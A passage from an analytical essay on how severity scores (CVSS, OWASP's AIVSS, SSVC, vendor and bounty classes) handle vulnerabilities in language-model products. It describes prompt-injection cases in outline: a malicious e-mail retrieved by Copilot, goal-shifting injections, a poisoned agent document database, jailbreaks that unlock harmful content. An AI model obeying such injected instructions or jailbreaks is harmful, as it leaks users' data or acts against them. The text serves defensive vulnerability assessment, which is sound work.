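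The NVD's analysts gave the same flaw 7.5. They agreed with Microsoft about everything except scope and integrity:

| Integrity impact | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 (NVD) | 8.6 |
| Low | 8.2 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

The disagreement about scope is over whether an employee's e-mail and documents are part of Copilot or separate systems that Copilot can reach, and either answer is defensible. On integrity, the NVD may have followed the record's one-sentence description, which mentions only information disclosure. Microsoft knew more about what the attacker could influence.

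Microsoft and the NVD also both scored the flaw as requiring no user interaction. But Copilot retrieved the malicious e-mail only when an employee asked it something, which a strict scorer might count as user interaction. That would lower Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 8.2 and the NVD's from 7.5 to 6.5. Three reasonable disagreements can therefore change the score of one well-documented flaw by almost three points.

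### What version 4.0 changes

CVSS 4.0 makes some of these choices easier. User interaction can now be "passive", which suits an employee who uses Copilot normally and never notices the attack. Instead of rating Scope, the scorer rates confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems the attack affects. The scorer still has to decide what counts as part of Copilot, but the vector (the string of letters that records the choices) shows more clearly what the scorer thought was damaged.

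Version 4.0 also separates the defences an attacker must overcome from conditions particular to a deployment, and it replaces the formula with a lookup table. According to OWASP's scoring guide, experts assign a score to each group of possible vectors, and the calculator subtracts a little if a flaw is milder than the worst one in its group.

Version 4.0 still does not account for success rates. A prompt injection that works once in 200 attempts can get the same score as one that always works, unless the scorer rates the attack's complexity as high because of the model's randomness.

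### One weakness in three deployments

Suppose three products use the same language model, which follows instructions hidden in text written by a stranger. The attacker needs no account, but a user has to ask the product to process the text. These conditions are the same for all three products, so each has an exploitability score of 2.84.

| Deployment | Worst result | Impact choices | CVSS 3.1 score |
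|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | A misleading summary | Integrity low | 4.3 |
| Assistant that reads mail and can contact outside addresses | Theft of the mailbox | Confidentiality high | 6.5 |
| Agent that can run commands | Control of the user's computer | All three high | 8.8 |

The score more than doubles even though the model and its weakness are the same. If the agent also processes incoming text without being asked, the score rises to 9.8.

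This makes an average per weakness hard to interpret. Suppose that in one year 80 of 100 prompt-injection records concern chatbots, 15 concern mail assistants and 5 concern agents, and the average score is 4.9. A few years later the counts are 10, 30 and 60, and the average is 7.7. Models may be no easier to fool than before, and may even be harder to fool.

Something like this could already explain the higher average score of the 2026 records for CWE-1427, many of which describe agents that can run code. There are so few records that the rise could also be due to chance.

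CVSS can account for deployment through its environmental metrics, which let a company rescore a flaw for its own systems, for example by giving confidentiality more weight in a hospital. But companies normally keep those scores private, and the CVE records that a ranking would use usually contain only base scores.

### Harms outside the score

Some harms hardly affect a CVSS score. If a jailbroken model explains how to make a nerve agent, nobody has lost private data, the service still works, and the attacker has altered only the answer they receive. A scorer could justifiably rate the integrity impact as low or none.

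The score also leaves out cost to the operator. An attacker who sends expensive requests to an AI service might raise its monthly bill from $1,000 to $100,000. If the service buys more computing power and keeps answering everyone, all three impacts are rated "none" and the score is zero. OWASP does cover this problem, under unbounded consumption, which rose from tenth place in its 2025 list for LLM applications to sixth in the 2026 list.

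Wrong decisions fit somewhat better, because a scorer can treat a manipulated loan approval as a loss of integrity. But CVSS has only two levels of integrity loss, so a wrongly refused loan and a wrongly doubled drug dose could both count as high. Version 4.0 has supplemental metrics for safety and difficulty of recovery, but they don't change the score, so a ranking based on the score wouldn't reflect them.

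A score for security flaws can reasonably leave out some of these harms. Leaving out runaway costs is harder to justify, because an attacker causes them deliberately and a developer can prevent them with a spending limit.

### A study of 56 attacks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems*, examined whether existing scores can tell attacks on language models apart. They collected 56 attacks from the literature, eight each of seven types: white-box jailbreaks, black-box jailbreaks, prompt injection, evasion, model extraction, model inference and poisoning. They scored each attack with four systems:

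- CVSS.
- DREAD, which averages marks out of ten for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability.
- OWASP's Risk Rating, an older method that multiplies likelihood by impact.
- SSVC, a decision tree that gives a priority instead of a number.

Three AI products did the rating: GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI. The researchers averaged the ratings and reviewed the reasoning behind them.

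The researchers found little variation in most of the individual metrics. The CVSS attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, and SSVC recorded a public proof of concept for 53. DREAD damage scores were mostly between 7 and 9, and their *coefficient of variation* (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was below 10 percent within five of the seven attack types. The researchers thought attack complexity was the only CVSS metric that distinguished the attacks reasonably well. They conclude that language models need their own scoring systems.

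The final CVSS scores vary more than this suggests. The paper's eight scores for black-box jailbreaks run from 5.4 to 8.2, and three don't match the vectors printed beside them. Two attacks with a score of 7.2 should have 5.8, and one with 5.4 should have 3.7. Correcting these three scores raises the coefficient of variation for this type from 12 to 21 percent. Four white-box jailbreaks share a vector that gives 7.5, but the paper wrongly gives one of them 7.1.

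The ratings also contradict one another. All eight black-box jailbreaks have a low confidentiality impact under CVSS but score 7 to 9 out of 10 for loss of confidentiality under OWASP's Risk Rating. PAIR, a method that finds jailbreaks automatically, has a high integrity impact in CVSS but scores only 1 out of 10 in the Risk Rating. Because the ratings are so inconsistent, a small difference between two attacks' scores means little.

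Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested the models they used as raters on nine older CVE records that already had human scores. The models reproduced the full CVSS vector for seven records, but those vectors may have been in their training data. They matched all the published SSVC values for only one of the nine. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments. Such changes could explain why an attack is no longer active, but not why its technical impact fell from total to partial.

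The human review may also have influenced the results. When GPT-4o gave two attacks identical Risk Rating marks, the researchers asked it for distinct evaluations, and it changed some of the marks. Their request therefore introduced variation, which is what the study was meant to measure.

Even perfect ratings would leave the main conclusion uncertain. Similar scores are a fault only if the attacks differ in severity, and the study has no independent measure of severity, such as losses from real incidents. It also has no comparison group of conventional attacks, so nobody can tell whether scores for 56 SQL injections would have varied more. Most importantly, the raters scored published attack methods rather than vulnerabilities in particular deployed products, so they had to guess what a successful attack would damage.

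### How AIVSS works

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for AI agents starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and tries to bring details of the deployment back into the rating. The current version dates from 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026) in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors:

| Factor | Full marks if the agent |
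|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in production or critical systems without human approval |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools |
| Language | Plans and uses tools on the basis of ordinary language |
| Context | Makes decisions from many signals in its environment |
| Non-determinism | Behaves unpredictably, with weak safeguards |
| Opacity | Leaves no way to trace why it acted |
| Persistence | Keeps memories from one session to the next |
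| Identity | Can take on other roles or permissions |
| Multi-agent | Works with other agents in complex ways |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

With *F* for the sum of the factors, *T* for a threat multiplier and *M* for a mitigation factor, the formulas are

$$Uplift = (10 - CVSS) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T$$

$$AIVSS = (CVSS + Uplift) \times M$$

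*T* is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if neither is known. *M* is 1 for weak or no mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift an online assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1. The assistant has no tools, but it gets the maximum score for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, and half the maximum for autonomy, so *F* is 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, and the AIVSS score is 7.1.

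In another example, a prompt injection makes an agent with powerful programming tools infect a company's internal systems. It scores 9.4 under CVSS and 9.9 under AIVSS. The gap between the two prompt injections is 7.3 points under CVSS and 2.8 under AIVSS.

The uplift closes part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so it raises low scores most. OWASP's ten examples range from 2.1 to 9.4 under CVSS and from 7.1 to 10.0 under AIVSS. AIVSS rates seven of them "critical" and three "high", while CVSS rates only three "critical". OWASP advises users to treat scores in the same band as equal, which leaves only two priority levels for ten quite different problems.

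The mitigation factor has the opposite effect. Strong mitigations cap the score at 6.7, which is "medium". They would lower the score of the agent that can infect a company's systems from 9.9 to 6.6, well below its CVSS score, which OWASP describes as the floor. This gives a company a good reason to convince its assessor that its mitigations are strong.

### Changes from version 0.5

Version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum and multiplied the result by the threat multiplier. It had no mitigation factor. The ten factors were slightly different too, with goal-driven planning in place of language. Four of the examples had the same CVSS scores and largely the same scenarios in both versions:

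| Scenario | CVSS 4.0 | AIVSS 0.5 | AIVSS 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection into an agent with programming tools | 9.4 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Malicious code in a software library that an agent uses | 9.3 | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| An employee poisons an agent's document database | 5.8 | 5.7 | 8.9 |
| Prompt injection that slowly shifts an assistant's goal | 2.1 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

OWASP needed a new formula because version 0.5 could understate the severity of flaws that would be equally bad in ordinary software. For example, it halved the severity of the malicious library, which gives an attacker full control of the host, because the agent's abilities contributed little to the attack.

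OWASP also changed the factor marks for that scenario. In version 0.5, the factors summed to 1.0, and OWASP explained that the agent was simply the victim of a traditional attack. In version 0.8, they sum to 6.5, with full marks for six factors. The new formula alone would have raised the score from 5.0 to 9.4, so the new marks made little difference here. They matter more when the CVSS score is low. With its old marks, the assistant whose goal shifts would score 5.2 under the new formula instead of 7.1, which would put it in a lower band.

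### Whether AIVSS scores are reliable

OWASP's document for version 0.8 doesn't report any test in which several people scored the same flaw independently, or compare scores with later attacks. The lower limit of 0.67 for mitigations is a provisional value that the project agreed on and plans to adjust when organisations report how well their mitigations work. The changed marks for the malicious library suggest that assessors could disagree a lot.

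The CVSS scores in the examples also need checking. OWASP marks user interaction as "active" in both prompt injections because the attacker has to write to the agent, but CVSS counts only participation by people other than the attacker. Llama's scores contained the same mistake in the study of 56 attacks, and Mansour Bahar and Wazan corrected it. With no user interaction, the flaw that shifts an assistant's goal would have a CVSS 4.0 score of 6.3 instead of 2.1, and an AIVSS score of 8.6. OWASP uses this flaw as its main example of a small technical problem that becomes serious in an agent, but much of the gap between its CVSS and AIVSS scores comes from the wrong user interaction value.

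In December 2025 OWASP asked contributors to the framework to rank its ten types of risk. OWASP presents the results as an external check, although contributors are not very independent of the framework. They ranked access-control violations first, followed closely by insecure interaction with critical systems and by goal manipulation. Goal manipulation has the lowest AIVSS score of the ten, so the survey hardly confirms the framework. The mismatch isn't decisive evidence against it, however, because contributors ranked whole types of risk, while each score is for a single scenario, and the goal manipulation scenario is deliberately mild.

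In version 0.5, OWASP said that it had adjusted the factor sums "to align with the specified risk ranking", so the resulting scores can't be used as evidence for that ranking.

### The case for and against more factors

OWASP argues for extending CVSS because an agent can make an ordinary flaw much worse. An SQL injection in a passive reporting tool exposes a database, but in an autonomous agent the same flaw could lead the agent to read the database, identify what is valuable and e-mail it to a competitor. Extending CVSS also keeps the 0-to-10 scale that security teams already use in their software and patching deadlines.

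However, CVSS 4.0 can already represent much of this difference through its ratings for other affected systems. OWASP tells assessors to base those ratings on everything the agent can reach through its tools and other agents. AIVSS then adds points for tools and multi-agent interaction, so the same property can raise the score twice.

Another problem is that OWASP weights all ten factors equally without justifying this with data. For example, two hypothetical systems might each have a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0. One is an agent that changes production systems on its own, but takes only structured commands and logs everything. It gets full marks for autonomy and tools, so *F* is 2. The other is a chatbot with no tools, but with a long memory and unpredictable answers that are hard to trace. It gets full marks for persistence, non-determinism and opacity, and half marks for language and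 context, so *F* is 4.

| Weights | Production agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| All factors equal | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Autonomy and tools count three times as much | 7.1 | 6.4 |

The order reverses, and the agent moves from "medium" to "high". The second set of weights has no more evidence behind it than the first, though many security specialists would prefer it.

A milder version of this criticism applies to CVSS. Experts chose the constants in version 3.1, such as 6.42, and the table in version 4.0 using their judgement. But people have applied CVSS to many thousands of vulnerabilities and can compare its scores with what attackers later did. AIVSS would need similar data before its extra factors could add more information than noise.

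For now, it seems better to record the factors separately. "Runs commands without approval" is useful to a defender on its own, and researchers could later test which factors predict real damage. Success rates could be recorded in the same way. Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest including them in future scores, but acknowledge that they are hard to measure.

### Decision trees

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of weights. An analyst answers a few questions and follows the tree to a result. Jonathan Spring, who co-wrote the CISA article on AI and secure design, helped develop it. CISA's labels for exploitation and automation in CVE records come from SSVC.

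The tree for suppliers has four inputs: whether anyone has exploited the flaw, how useful it is to an attacker, whether it gives partial or total control, and whether the effect on public safety is minimal or significant. Usefulness depends on whether attackers can automate the attack and whether each target holds a lot of value. The result is one of four priorities: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate.

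Suppose someone has publicly demonstrated the attack on the model that follows hidden instructions, and attackers can automate it. In the chatbot, the attacker gains little from each victim and has only partial control, and public safety is hardly affected, so the tree gives "scheduled". In an agent that runs commands at power companies, the attacker gains a lot from each victim and has total control, and public safety is significantly affected, so the tree gives "immediate". Anyone who disagrees with a result can identify the answer they would change.

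The tree is coarse, though. In the study of 56 attacks, it rated six of the eight white-box jailbreaks "immediate", the highest priority, so a supplier with all six flaws would still have to decide which to fix first. The rating also rests on the assumption that the supplier can produce a fix, which may be impossible for a jailbreak of a model that people have already downloaded.

OWASP is drafting an SSVC method for agents to go with AIVSS. The two would work together more easily if the SSVC decision tree used the agent's properties directly instead of a score that already combines them.

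### Severity classes for vendors and bounties

Microsoft's published severity guide for AI systems sorts vulnerabilities into classes. A prompt injection is "critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without any click, and "important" if the user has to do something. The scheme is simpler than CVSS but follows much the same logic. EchoLeak is critical because it needed no click. The scheme doesn't cover harmful content, which Microsoft handles separately from security vulnerabilities.

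*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, has proposed a CVSS-style severity rating for jailbreaks. The rating is based on the capabilities a jailbreak unlocks, its scope and how easily people can deploy it. Anthropic had earlier published a draft severity framework developed with its partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing software with AI.

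These scales account for the capability a jailbreak unlocks, which CVSS leaves out. But some of their criteria would distort a ranking. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, which describes the scoring method of an AI bug-bounty programme, a jailbreak is more severe if it works on more models and on models from more vendors. If each affected model also gets its own record, a formula that multiplies frequency by severity counts the number of affected models twice.

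The company that assigns a severity class may also have to pay the bounty or delay a release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that AI companies listen to reports from his testing organisation, FAR.AI, but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Among leading developers, he credits only OpenAI and Anthropic with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Severity classes from bounties would therefore cover few companies, and each company would apply its own standard.

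### Which scores could be averaged

OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores because they are *ordinal*. A higher score means a more severe flaw, but going from 5 to 6 may not be the same increase in severity as going from 9 to 10. The same objection applies to CVSS. Suppose weakness A has two records, scored 9.8 and 4.3, and weakness B has two records, both scored 7.5. B has the higher average, 7.5 against 7.05, but if a flaw scored 9.8 typically does ten times as much damage as one scored 7.5, A is much worse.

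| Score | Average over a weakness? | Safer summary |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 | As a rough guide, within one type of deployment | Share of records at 7.0 or above |
| CVSS 4.0 | The same, but never mixed with 3.1 | Share of records at 7.0 or above |
| AIVSS 0.8 | No | Share in each severity band |
| SSVC | No, because it gives no number | Share marked "immediate" |
| Vendor and bounty classes | No | Share in each class, for one vendor at a time |

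The shares still depend on where people deploy models. Statisticians have the same problem when they compare death rates in a young country and an old one, and they solve it by applying both countries' rates to the same mix of ages. A ranking could apply the same mix of deployments to every weakness and every year. If *q* is the share of severe records for a weakness in deployment *d*, and *w* is that deployment's fixed weight, the standardised share is

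$$Q = \sum_d w_d \times q_d$$

Suppose that 5 percent of prompt-injection records for chatbots are severe, 40 percent for mail assistants and 90 percent for agents that run commands. With fixed weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the standardised share of severe records is 32.5 percent. This share changes only if prompt injection becomes more or less severe within a type of deployment, not if agents become more common. The weights should reflect how people use AI, so somebody would have to revise them every few years and recalculate the earlier rankings.
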